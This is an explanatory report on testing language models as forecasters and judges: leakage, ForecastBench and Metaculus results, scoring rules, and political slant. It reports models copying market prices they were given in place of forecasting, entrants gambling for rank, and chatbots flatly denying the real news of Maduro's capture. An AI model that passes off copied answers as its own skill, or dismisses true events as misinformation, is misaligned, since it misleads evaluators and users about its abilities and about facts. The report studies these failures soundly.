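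If talkie's verdict on interracial marriage came from the chat version, it shows that modern attitudes have not taken over completely. Yakura and colleagues say in one place that the model is instruction-tuned and in another that it is not. One test is to give talkie the same moral sentences before and after post-training. If the verdicts differ, the modern judge is a likely cause, though the etiquette manuals could also be.

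To keep modern influence out of the 1913 model's answers, Luo and colleagues accepted a training answer only if all its words, apart from common function words such as "the", appeared in a passage from before 1914. This excludes modern vocabulary, but modern models still wrote some of the questions and helped select the examples. A selector that favours passages with acceptable opinions could make the model's attitudes more modern without adding any modern words. Luo and colleagues warn that later social values are difficult to detect because a tester has to draw out particular answers and judge them.

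### From historical models to current assistants

Talkie is much less capable than current assistants. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 866 questions based on texts from 1831 to 1930. On knowledge and inference questions, talkie's chat version scored 23 out of 100 and GPT-6 Astra scored 96. On writing a passage that suited a particular period and author, talkie scored 33 and Astra 71. If talkie applies a principle to one case but not another, it may have misunderstood the second case, so inconsistent answers are weak evidence that it lacks a value.

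GPT-6 Astra's higher score does not make it a substitute for a model trained on old text. Underwood and colleagues found that recent models asked to write in a period style still exaggerate the differences between the past and modern norms. For instance, they add "thee" and "thou" where nobody would have used them and make female characters too pious. A modern model told to judge interracial marriage like someone from 1930 may likewise caricature the period's morals. Underwood and colleagues also measured the probability that models gave to authentic period answers, and talkie did slightly better than its modern twin and the other open models they tested.

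Post-training is another reason for caution. Levine and colleagues tried to keep modern influence out of talkie, whereas developers train current assistants towards particular values. Training text may therefore explain more of talkie's stances than of a current assistant's.

Models with more recent cutoffs would be easier to compare with current assistants. According to Luo and colleagues, other researchers have trained families of models with a cutoff for each year from 2000 to 2024, the largest with 4 billion parameters. A tester could ask each model in such a family about same-sex marriage, which Swiss voters approved in September 2021, and see whether support changes gradually as the cutoffs get later or jumps once they pass the vote. A gradual change would suggest that the wider debate in the training text shaped the answers, while a jump would suggest that reports of the result did.

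## Writing questions whose answers do not yet exist

In a prospective test, the tester asks a current model about a future event and records its answers before the outcome exists. The tester doesn't need to find a model that knows nothing about a past event, and neither the model's true cutoff nor the quality of a search engine's date filter matters. However, the tester has to wait for the outcome and write the questions without knowing which will turn out to be interesting.

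### From question to score

Suppose a tester in December 2026 wants to measure how well Claude Fable 5.1 forecasts Swiss politics. The tester first chooses a source of questions, such as every bill on parliament's spring agenda. Using every item from a fixed source stops the tester from picking questions that suit the model. It also includes bills that will quietly stall, not just those that will make the news.

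Each question needs a resolution rule that specifies what counts as each answer and which source determines the result. "Will Switzerland have a fireworks law by the end of 2027?" is ambiguous because parliament might pass a law in 2027 that takes effect in 2028, or the government might issue a temporary ordinance. A better question is "Will both chambers approve a federal law against the sale of noisy fireworks in a final vote by 31 December 2027, according to the official record?" The rule should also cover when to cancel a question, because even forecasting sites with professional question writers often have to cancel questions or settle disputes about the answers.

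Before running the model, the tester writes down its exact version, the full prompt, any search tools and settings, the number of runs and how their results will be combined. Researchers often fail to report such details. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of 12 benchmark papers in which some did not describe the software around the model, and none of the eight papers on agents gave the cost of running them.

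The tester then publishes the answers with a time stamp so that any later change can be detected. If other people might copy the answers, the tester can instead publish a hash, a short string computed from the answer file that would no longer match if anyone changed an answer. Once the outcomes are known, the tester applies the resolution rules and scores every question with a formula chosen at the start.

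### Copied forecasts and lucky runs

A prospective test rules out leakage through the model's weights and through its search results, provided the outcome is still undetermined when the model answers. For its spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Answering in January required a real forecast, but by the last week of March most of the deliveries would already have happened.

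The model can still copy somebody else's forecast. ForecastBench, the public benchmark that Zhang and Stadie used, gives some models the current prediction-market price in the prompt. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger report in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it received. It submitted the exact market price on 26 of 122 questions. Its forecasts were good, but they are weak evidence of its own forecasting ability.

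Most models would have scored better by copying the price, as would the one Alur and colleagues tested. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench's data, compared the benchmark's own test models with and without the price. On a scale where answering 50% every time scores 50, the models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored about 71.

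Metaculus tries to prevent copying by hiding forecasts. It counts only the forecasts that stand when it first reveals the community's prediction, and its professional forecasters answer the same questions in a private project. A bot with web search might still find a similar question on another site. Paleka and colleagues suggest giving every model the crowd's forecast and scoring only how much the model improves on it.

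Time stamps also don't stop a developer from entering twenty versions of a model and later advertising the best one. Dominus compared 527 ForecastBench entries with the market price and found 90 that were not clearly worse. Two of the 90 looked significantly better than the market, which is about as many as would by chance if none had a real advantage. A developer can avoid this problem by naming one main entry before the outcomes are known and reporting all the others alongside it.

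### How ForecastBench works

ForecastBench automates most of these steps. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the original version, which drew on four forecasting platforms and five data sources. The table shows how many questions each supplied to the bank used for the benchmark's rounds.

| Source | Material | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | Forecasting platform | 18 |
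| Manifold | Play-money prediction market | 405 |
| Metaculus | Forecasting platform | 722 |
| Polymarket | Real-money prediction market | 915 |
| ACLED | Conflicts and protests by country | 3,220 |
| DBnomics | Temperatures at French weather stations | 52 |
| FRED | Economic and financial statistics | 166 |
| Wikipedia | Chess ratings, swimming records, vaccines | 428 |
| Yahoo! Finance | Share prices | 509 |

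Users of the four platforms write the "market" questions, and ForecastBench gives priority to heavily traded ones. Its software generates the "dataset" questions from templates. One example is whether the Philippines would have more riots in the 30 days before 27 December 2025 than in an average 30-day period over the preceding year. Templates make it easy to resolve questions automatically, but Paleka and colleagues object that answering them is more like predicting a few specific data series than exercising general judgment. They also point out that over half the question bank concerns security and defence. The rounds are less lopsided because ForecastBench is designed to draw equally from each source.

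Every second Sunday, the original version of ForecastBench released 1,000 questions. Half were single questions and half were pairs, for which a model had to give the probability of each combination of answers. For dataset questions, the model also had to give forecasts for eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead. ForecastBench fixed the questions ten days before the deadline so that people had time to answer, but gave them to model developers only 24 hours before the deadline, when nobody could realistically answer so many by hand.

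For comparison, Karger and colleagues put 200 of the single questions to two groups of people. One was 500 members of the public, who each answered 20 questions in an hour, giving about 49 forecasts per question. The other was 39 superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting tournaments, who had nine days. About halfway through, the superforecasters could see one another's forecasts and discuss them. They gave about eight forecasts per question, though only three on some. The researchers used each group's median as its forecast.

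Many market questions take years to resolve, so ForecastBench got early results by provisionally scoring forecasts on open questions against the crowd's forecast from the day before. But, as Paleka and colleagues note, a model that finds and copies the crowd's forecast will do well on such a measure whether or not the crowd is right.

In October 2025, ForecastBench cut its rounds to 500 questions and split its rankings into one for models without tools or market prices and one that allows any method. New models now appear in the rankings only after 50 days, because earlier scores are too unstable. According to *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, developers currently have until midnight UTC on the day the questions appear to submit forecasts. ForecastBench publishes the forecasts a day later and starts resolving them after two weeks.

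The October redesign also introduced scores adjusted for question difficulty, because testers cannot ask a new model an old question prospectively. The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024 and GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025, so they had no questions in common. Comparing them depends entirely on other models that link the two periods. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, acknowledged in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that this comparison becomes less reliable over time. It announced a new superforecaster round for the autumn, along with new dataset questions and questions that ask for a range of values instead of a yes or no.

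### Questions written or chosen afterwards

A backtest can give away answers even if the model's weights and search results contain nothing from after the forecast date. Paleka and colleagues imagine a 2025 backtest that includes a question someone might have asked in 2021: will Queen Elizabeth II live to be 100? She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the tester already has an answer in 2025, it must be no. A model that knows when the test takes place can work this out without knowing anything about her health. This is called logical leakage, where a question's inclusion in the test rules out some of its answers. A tester in December 2026 could use the same question without this problem, because the answer would be known by then whether it was yes or no.

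Questions with distant deadlines can leak their answers in the same way. A dataset that Danny Halawi and colleagues published in 2024 contains only questions resolved between June 2023 and January 2024. One asks whether Sudan will experience a civil war before 2036, and it could have resolved that early only if the answer was yes. Paleka and colleagues found that the resolution date revealed the answer to at least 3.8% of the questions in this dataset and at least 10% of those in a dataset by Zhengwei Tao and colleagues.

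Even if only 10% of the questions have this problem, a model that answers them all perfectly would improve its overall Brier score by 0.02, assuming it would otherwise average 0.2 on them. That is as large as the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters on ForecastBench in October 2025. Testers can avoid the problem by keeping only questions whose answer they could have verified by the test date, whatever it turned out to be.

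Prospective tests need a similar rule for scoring. One ForecastBench question asks whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. If a tester scores whatever has resolved by 2028, this question counts only if somebody has already landed. The early results will therefore contain too many events that happened, which favours models that expect too much change. Selecting questions by their deadline is better than selecting them by whether they have resolved.

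Questions written from news articles have a different bias. A tester who needs thousands of questions can have a language model write them from articles about past events, but newspapers mostly report things that happened, such as schools closing in Nevada this week, and not schools staying open in Washington. One question in a dataset by Hui Dai and colleagues asks whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand, so the question itself suggests that the answer is yes. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the dataset's questions are similarly over-specific, though they call this a subjective judgment.

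DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, was trained on earlier questions from the dataset and tested on later ones to measure how much a question's wording reveals its answer. It had no news articles and could not have memorized the outcomes, yet it answered over 80% of the yes/no questions correctly, compared with 50% for always giving the same answer. On questions with four options, where guessing gets 25%, it scored up to 80%. It scored only 55% and 59% on questions that people had written for Metaculus and Manifold, so most of the clues probably came from the way the dataset's questions were generated.

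Dai and colleagues tried to balance their dataset by adding slightly altered questions with the opposite answer, but these can be just as oddly specific as the originals. A safer method is to write questions only from articles published before the forecast date. For example, a July article announcing the Swiss fireworks vote cannot contain the result. The tester still has to resolve the questions, and automated resolution makes mistakes. Earlier work by Paleka's group reported error rates of 1% to 5%.

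### Benchmarks that keep adding new items

Some tests can be scored without waiting for future events. LiveCodeBench, for example, keeps adding problems from recent programming contests, so a tester can immediately score a model on problems released after its cutoff. Such rolling benchmarks are quick and repeatable, but the answers exist from the start, so developers can train the next model on them.

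How long an item stays clean depends on how often new models appear. A contest problem from March 2026 falls after GPT-5.6 Sol's stated cutoff but before GPT-6 Astra's. GPT-6 Astra came out in September, so the problem was usable with OpenAI's newest model for at most about six months. FutureSearch has to keep replacing its saved collections for the same reason, and they have gone out of date at least as fast.

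*Is Your LLM Outdated?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced *FreshBench*, which adds questions from prediction markets. One question asked for Joe Biden's approval rating on 7 June 2024, with answers in bands of two percentage points. The benchmark uses each model's release date as its boundary.

Newly published text can still cover old material. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o classify a sample of newly published articles, and it classified 98% of those from Wikipedia as being about historical subjects, compared with 8% of those from the BBC. A new contest problem can likewise be an old one with different names and numbers, so testers should search for earlier versions before treating it as unseen.

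### Many questions about one event

A large number of forecasts can contain little information. In an original ForecastBench round, a model had to give 11,250 probabilities. According to the ForecastBench (2025) conference slides, 250 of the paired questions came from datasets. Each pair had four combinations and eight dates, so these pairs accounted for 8,000 of the probabilities. Many of those 8,000 depended on the same share price or the same country's riots.

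If every pair of scores has the same correlation ρ, then n questions give an average score as precise as

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent questions would. Suppose a tester had asked, before the fireworks vote, whether each of Switzerland's 26 cantons would support the ban. A national swing would have moved most of them together. With a correlation of 0.5, the 26 questions would be worth 26 / 13.5, or about two independent ones. Asking about every municipality would not help, because at that correlation the effective number can never exceed two.

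Even weak correlations between outcomes can greatly reduce the effective sample size. Paleka and colleagues describe a hidden coin toss that affects a long series of later tosses. Each later toss has a two-thirds chance of heads if the hidden coin lands heads, and a one-third chance if it lands tails. Any two later tosses have a correlation of only 1/9, but for a forecaster who gives every toss the same probability of heads, other than 50%, a thousand tosses are worth fewer than nine independent ones.

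The example also shows why the winner of a contest may not be the best forecaster. Somebody who doesn't know how the hidden coin landed should answer 50% every time, for a Brier score of 0.25. A forecaster who gambles on heads and answers two-thirds every time averages about 0.22 if right and 0.33 if wrong. Gambling is worse on average, but if one rival gambles on heads and another on tails, one of them will almost certainly beat the forecaster who answers 50% in a long contest. Many questions about 2025, such as whether the government would resume collecting student loan payments, depended in this way on the 2024 US presidential election.

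Metaculus has proposed giving correlated questions less weight. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing models over several separate periods, moving the forecast date as well as the resolution dates, so that a given election is still undecided in only one of them. This takes longer. Twenty unrelated Swiss votes would test a model's skill far better than 26 cantonal results from one ballot, but collecting them could take two years, and by then the developer would probably have replaced the model. In its model rankings, Metaculus counts only forecasts made within a year of a model's first one, to limit the recency effect. Short-term questions give quicker results, but a model that forecasts next week well may not forecast next year well.

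## Scoring forecasts and reading tournament results

Once the questions have resolved, the tester needs a formula to score the forecast probabilities against the outcomes. A badly chosen formula can favour forecasters who exaggerate, and the tester then learns little about what they believed.

### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. The Brier score is proper. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 70% chance that the Swiss parliament will pass a fireworks law by the end of 2027. An answer of 0.7 scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the law passes and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not, so the forecaster expects 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. An answer of 1.0 scores 0 if the law passes and 1 if it does not, so the forecaster expects 0.30, which is worse.

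In general, a forecaster who believes p and answers q expects a score of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The term p(1 − p) comes from the uncertainty of the event, which no answer can reduce. The penalty for misreporting is (q − p)², which is zero only when q equals p.

Some reasonable-looking formulas lack this property. If the tester scored the plain distance between forecast and outcome, the same forecaster would expect a score of 0.42 by answering 0.7 and 0.30 by answering 1.0, so exaggerating would improve the expected score. Accuracy, the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%, gives the same credit for 51% as for 99%.

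The logarithmic score is also proper. It is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened, so it is zero for a certain and correct forecast and negative otherwise. It penalizes confident mistakes much more than the Brier score does. If the forecaster who believes 70% raises the stated forecast from 99% to 100%, the expected Brier score barely changes, from 0.294 to 0.300, but the expected logarithmic score drops from −1.39 to minus infinity. To avoid extremely bad scores, Metaculus rejects numeric forecasts that put almost no probability inside a question's permitted range. It acknowledges that bots therefore avoid the penalty for their worst forecasts.

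Even under a proper scoring rule, forecasters can score better by misreporting their beliefs if some questions are resolved incorrectly. If 2% of the recorded answers are wrong at random, a forecaster who is certain of an outcome gets the best expected score by reporting 98%.

Scores from different sets of questions are also hard to compare. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 toss-up questions and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but answers 50% to every toss-up averages a Brier score of 0.125. Another who gives every rare event a 5% chance but scores 0.15 on the toss-ups, instead of 0.25, averages about 0.10 and looks better, though somebody worried about rare disasters might prefer the first.

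### Calibration

Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they consider 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Testers usually check this by grouping similar forecasts and comparing the average forecast in each group with the share of events that happened. If a model assigns a 90% probability to each event in a group and only 75% of them happen, the model is overconfident in that range.

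A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing much. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a conclave of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. Suppose a second forecaster gives five front-runners 10% each and the rest 0.5% each, and one of the front-runners wins. The second forecaster is worse calibrated, because one in five of the 10% forecasts came true, but is clearly more useful. The Brier score, where lower is better, ranks them correctly, at 0.0085 for the second forecaster and 0.0099 for the first. Testers should therefore report a proper score alongside calibration.

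### Scores relative to a crowd or to rivals

A forecaster's score depends heavily on how hard the questions were. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) points out that even a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions ask whether the sun will rise. Testers therefore compare forecasters with a crowd or with one another.

For questions from prediction markets, ForecastBench's tournament ranking subtracts the market price's Brier score from the forecaster's. A result of zero means the forecaster did as well as the market, and a negative one means it did better. ForecastBench then converts the result, s, into an index where higher is better:

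index = 100 × (1 − √(s + C))

C is the market's average Brier score over all resolved questions, so the index changes as the pool of questions changes. Dominus found that the superforecasters' index for market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts dated from 2024 and s had stayed at −0.0173. The newer questions were harder, which raised C, so index values from different months are not comparable.

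Metaculus's peer score measures how much better a forecaster did than the other entrants on the same question, and all entrants' scores add up to zero. To compare two teams, Metaculus uses a head-to-head score based on the logarithmic rule. If the bots gave 60% to an event that happened and the professionals gave 75%, the bots score 100 × ln(0.60 / 0.75) = −22.

### How a gamble can win

Relative scores are still proper if forecasters cannot influence their rivals' answers. But contests usually reward the highest rank, so gambling on a shared cause, as with the hidden coin toss, can be the best way to come first.

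Suppose ten equally skilled forecasters answer 30 questions that all depend heavily on one evenly balanced election. Nine hedge, and the tenth answers every question as if one candidate had already won. If that candidate wins, the tenth forecaster will almost certainly come first. If not, they will almost certainly come last. They therefore have roughly a 50% chance of winning the contest despite a worse expected score, while each of the others has less than a 6% chance.

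Some people deliberately gamble in forecasting contests. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 contest, who said he had structured his answers to maximize his chance of winning. He also favoured answers that few competitors shared. It is unclear whether current models gamble in this way, because their answers to related questions are often inconsistent. But a leaderboard can have the same problem even when nobody is gambling on purpose. If many models have different biases, the top one may simply have the bias that suited that year's events.

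Results from the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and bots, suggest that luck matters a lot. According to Astral Codex Ten, only two people and two bots from the spring 2026 top ten were in the top ten again partway through the summer contest.

### Parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several AI systems had probably matched superforecasters on ForecastBench. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. If this system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was between 14% and 16%.

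Two forecasters may differ in skill even when a comparison finds no difference between them, and many of the confidence intervals were wide enough to overlap substantially. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which no AI system had done before. The Institute considers market questions a better test of human-like skill than questions generated from data series, because many of them require judgment about one-off events.

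Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* (2026) that the comparison used a single set of human forecasts from July 2024 and that the superforecasters had worked largely alone, with little chance to update. The second objection is only partly fair, since they could see and discuss one another's forecasts for about half of the nine days. But they did not keep revising their answers as news arrived, which Good Judgment considers essential to their method. The human result also rests on little data, since only 57 of the market questions the superforecasters had answered had resolved by August 2026, according to Dominus.

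Good Judgment also doubts that market questions differ much from data questions. Two of the Institute's examples of market questions are whether Messi will score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record. A sports database is a good starting point for the first, and a temperature series for the second.

### Can anyone beat the market price?

Only two entries in Dominus's comparison looked better than the market. Cassi's system had a Brier score 0.022 lower than the market's, and the superforecasters' score was 0.017 lower. After correcting for the 527 entries tested, neither difference was significant, while 442 entries did significantly worse than the market.

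Dominus argues that the two results don't need the correction because other people had singled out both entrants beforehand. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, but the Institute had singled out Cassi's system because it was already at the top of the ranking, so it may still have been selected partly by luck.

ForecastBench scores entrants against the market price on the day forecasts are due, which is ten days newer than the price in the prompt. This made the test slightly harder. Where Dominus had both prices, the newer one had a Brier score of 0.077 and the older one 0.084, so an entrant could improve a little on the price it was shown and still lose to the market. The Institute told Dominus that the newer price is the right standard because tournament systems have tools. A system with web search could look that price up.

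Dominus does not dispute the Institute's finding that the best AI systems are probably as accurate as the superforecasters. That could be true even if neither can reliably beat the market.

It is hard to tell how many entrants copied the market. One anonymous entry among the top 30 was within half a percentage point of the market price on 67% of its forecasts. But about half of all market questions had a price within five points of 0% or 100%, where a competent forecaster working independently would often give a probability close to the market price.

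Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* backtest of US interest-rate decisions in which an AI system did about as well as the market and, according to its written reasoning, relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment contrasts this with September 2025, when its superforecasters were 100% certain of a rate cut and the market probability was in the low 90s. That example is weak evidence of greater skill. If the market was at 92%, certainty improved the Brier score by only 0.0064, and one correct forecast cannot show whether the certainty was justified.

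### Professionals against bots on Metaculus

Metaculus compares people and bots on new questions each season. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) analyses the spring 2026 tournament, in which ten professional forecasters and 173 bots answered the same 99 questions. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it, while the bots had the last hour and a half of that period.

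Metaculus formed a bot team from the ten bots that had done best on other questions in the tournament. Choosing the ten best on the 99 shared questions would have favoured bots that were lucky on them. Metaculus then combined each team's forecasts, using the median for yes/no questions, and compared the results. The table gives the bot team's average head-to-head score in each season with a professional comparison. Negative scores mean the professionals did better.

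| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | not given (p = 0.935) |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports the summer result, which is a statistical tie. If every question had been yes/no, a score of −20 would mean that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, and −0.26 would mean about 0.3% less. The improvement since mid-2025 is large, but the change from spring to summer could easily be due to chance.

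The average can be near zero even when one side does better on most questions. In spring, the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Metaculus also ranked everyone individually, and nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in spring, while four did in summer. Combining forecasts helps only if the added forecasters are good enough. The ten-bot team nearly matched the professionals in summer, but a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

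Good Judgment wrote in July that Metaculus's professionals had led the bots by a large margin in every quarterly competition, which is roughly true of the seasons up to mid-2025 but not of the two in 2026. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), the forecaster Robert de Neufville concludes that the best language models are now close to the best people on social and political questions, having written a year earlier that they could not compete. He works with Preseen, a company that makes forecasting bots, and one of its bots had come third in the spring Metaculus Cup. AFP reported in October that bots took the top two places in the summer cup.

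### What evaluators can borrow from tournaments

Tournaments are also useful to evaluators who want to study a model's behaviour rather than rank it. Entrants commit to their answers before the outcome is known, so nobody can reinterpret a vague answer afterwards. They all answer the same questions, so a difference between two models cannot come from one getting easier questions. People's forecasts help show whether a habit is specific to models or common to anyone answering those questions.

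Repeated rounds show whether a result lasts. A model that overestimates the chance of new laws in one parliamentary session may have been unlucky, but one that does so in five sessions probably has a disposition to overestimate it. The evaluator has to follow the same model throughout, and the model behind an entrant's name can change. Metaculus, for example, lets developers change their bots, including the underlying model, during a season. Its own bots stay the same within each season, and its *FutureEval* also runs major models on a fixed prompt, which makes comparisons between models much cleaner.

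In spring, Metaculus ran eight models at two levels of reasoning effort, and all eight scored better at the higher level. They all answered the same questions, so this is weaker evidence than eight independent comparisons would be.

Models with similar accuracy can still have different dispositions. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) had four models forecast the tournament's 104 matches in advance. They made similar predictions and did not beat the betting market, but they differed sharply in calibration and in how carefully they bet.

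Overconfidence is the most familiar of these habits. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites work by Nel in which leading models were overconfident on 300 prediction-market questions, and most did worse than the base rate. Models can also favour "yes" or "no" regardless of the question. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) measured this bias on a scale where negative numbers mean too many "no" answers. GPT-4o scored −0.6 and GPT-5.4 scored +0.2, but both were close to chance after the study corrected for this bias. The same study found that some models favour particular dates. Llama 3.3's predictions clustered around mid-2025, which would make it look skilled if many of the events happened to fall then.

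### Beliefs and wishes

A forecast is evidence of what a model believes and how it handles uncertainty, but not direct evidence of which outcome it prefers. A model that gave the Swiss fireworks ban a 30% chance in July might have favoured it, opposed it or had no preference. The tester can't score that preference after the vote either, because the result doesn't make a preference right or wrong.

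Wishes might still affect forecasts indirectly. People often overestimate the chance of outcomes they hope for, and a model might do the same. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, tried to measure such optimism without waiting for outcomes. They asked 16 models for the probability of success in 60 invented scenarios and, separately, for the probability of failure. For each scenario, they calculated

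skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

A positive skew is labeled optimistic and a negative one pessimistic. Fourteen models had a positive skew, including GPT-5.4 at +10.0, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had negative skews.

The skew is the probability of success plus the probability of failure, minus 100, so swapping success and failure doesn't change it. GPT-5.4's two probabilities added up to about 110 on average. It may have been too optimistic about success, but it may equally have overestimated the probability of whichever outcome the question named. The experiment shows that the models' probabilities are inconsistent, but the skew alone cannot show that they lean towards good outcomes.

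### A test for politically slanted errors

Real outcomes provide a better test. The tester collects political questions that have resolved and separates the outcomes that one side would welcome from those that the other side would welcome. If P is the forecast and Y the outcome, coded 0 or 1, then

slant = mean of (P − Y) for the left's outcomes − mean of (P − Y) for the right's outcomes

Suppose a model gives the left's outcomes an average chance of 46%, and 40% of them happen. It gives the right's outcomes an average chance of 41%, and 39% of them happen. The errors are +6 and +2 points, and subtracting the second from the first gives a slant of 4 points towards the left. A model that overestimates the chance of every named event by the same amount has a slant of zero, because the subtraction removes the shared error.

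The tester should also match the two sets of questions on how often outcomes of their kind usually happen and on whether those outcomes involve change. If the left mostly wants new laws and the right mostly wants to keep old ones, a model that overestimates the chance of change will look left-wing. A model that pulls all its forecasts towards 50% will seem to favour whichever side's outcomes happen less often. People from both sides should classify the outcomes before anyone sees the forecasts.

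With a typical error of 0.4 (a Brier score of 0.16), a tester would need about 1,600 independent questions for each side to have an 80% chance of detecting a slant of 4 percentage points. Questions that depend on the same election are far from independent. If the left narrowly loses, even a fair forecaster will appear to have overestimated the left on all of them.

Comparing forecasts with market prices instead of outcomes greatly reduces the noise. If the model's forecasts typically differ from the price by 10 points, about 100 questions for each side would be enough. But this comparison measures only how the model leans relative to traders, who may also have a slant.

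Several studies have used parts of this design. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) compared models' predictions of how voters would rate the 2024 US presidential candidates with five polls. All nine models in the comparison overestimated Kamala Harris's favourability, and their median prediction was 10 to 15 points above the poll average. The errors for Donald Trump were smaller and went in both directions. These results are consistent with a slant towards Harris, but they cover only one pair of candidates and involve opinion polls rather than events. Some models also refused to answer, so the sample may not be representative.

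*Testing Cross-Model Consistency in Economic and Policy Predictions* asked three models to project the US economy in 2025 under Harris and under Trump. All three projected better results under Harris. Nobody can score the Harris projections, because she lost. The models' projections may reflect a slant or a defensible assessment of the two candidates' policies.

In *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) had models predict the results of published economic research. They chose 878 findings on which supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would expect different results, such as the effect of a minimum wage on hiring. On average, 20 models correctly predicted 70.3% of the findings that favoured the interventionist view and 59.8% of those that favoured the market view. Seventeen models were more accurate on the interventionist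 findings, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 were slightly more accurate on the market ones.

The gap in accuracy makes the slant look larger than it is. The interventionist view was correct for 57.7% of the findings, and 59.5% of the models' answers that matched either view were interventionist, so the models leaned towards intervention by only about 2 points on the forecast-minus-outcome measure. A model that had only learned which kind of result is more common would also do better on findings where the interventionist view was correct. Since the papers were already published, the models may also have memorized some of the results.

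*Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* (Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing forecasts of real events, though the sides were Russia and Ukraine. It used 65 prediction-market questions about control of territory and measured the models' errors against later market prices. Without news articles, three models overestimated Russian captures by an average of 2.0 points. With a full set of English-language sources, including news, they overestimated them by 3.4 points. The market overestimated captures by 3.5 points compared with what happened, so the models' true errors were probably larger. Adding Ukrainian military sources reduced the lean in all three models.

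Khandoga and colleagues attribute most of the distortion to the sources, so the results don't show that the models wanted Russia to win. They counted 2.3 to 3.7 times as many verbs of attack for Russia as for Ukraine in the models' written reasoning. They also tested a model whose training data extended past the outcomes. When the English sources raised its estimate of the chance of a Russian capture, the change was in the wrong direction 72% of the time, about as often as for the other models.

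A slant in a model's political forecasts could likewise come from what it has read, and a model might overestimate an outcome it disfavors as well as one it favors. No study here applies the full test to matched political outcomes from both sides. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) offers some material for it, including forecasts by three AI systems, experts and the Metaculus community. A tester could run the same questions with no articles, with articles from left-leaning outlets and with articles from right-leaning ones. If the slant changes with the articles, the model's own preferences are a poor explanation for it.

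## How models react to events they have not heard of

A model can forecast an event without accepting that it happened, but it has to accept that the event happened before it can judge it. If a tester asks Claude Fable 5.1, whose training data end in June 2026, whether the Swiss were right to back a ban on noisy fireworks, the model first hears of the vote from the question. It may doubt the news, decline to comment, or answer more guardedly than it would about a vote covered in its training data.

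These reactions can be mistaken for the effect of missing memories. Suppose a model favours animal protection in 80% of its answers about old votes but only 56% of those about new ones. The model may have been repeating opinions it had read about the old votes, but it would also score 56% if it took no side on 30% of the new votes and favoured animal protection in 80% of the rest.

### Denying the news

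On 3 January 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later, Brian Barrett of *Wired* asked several chatbots about it. Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* quotes Barrett's account and reports that Claude and Google's chatbot handled the question properly, but ChatGPT and Perplexity did not. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and attributed the confusion to sensational headlines and social media. Perplexity answered that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025" and that reports to the contrary probably came from misinformation.

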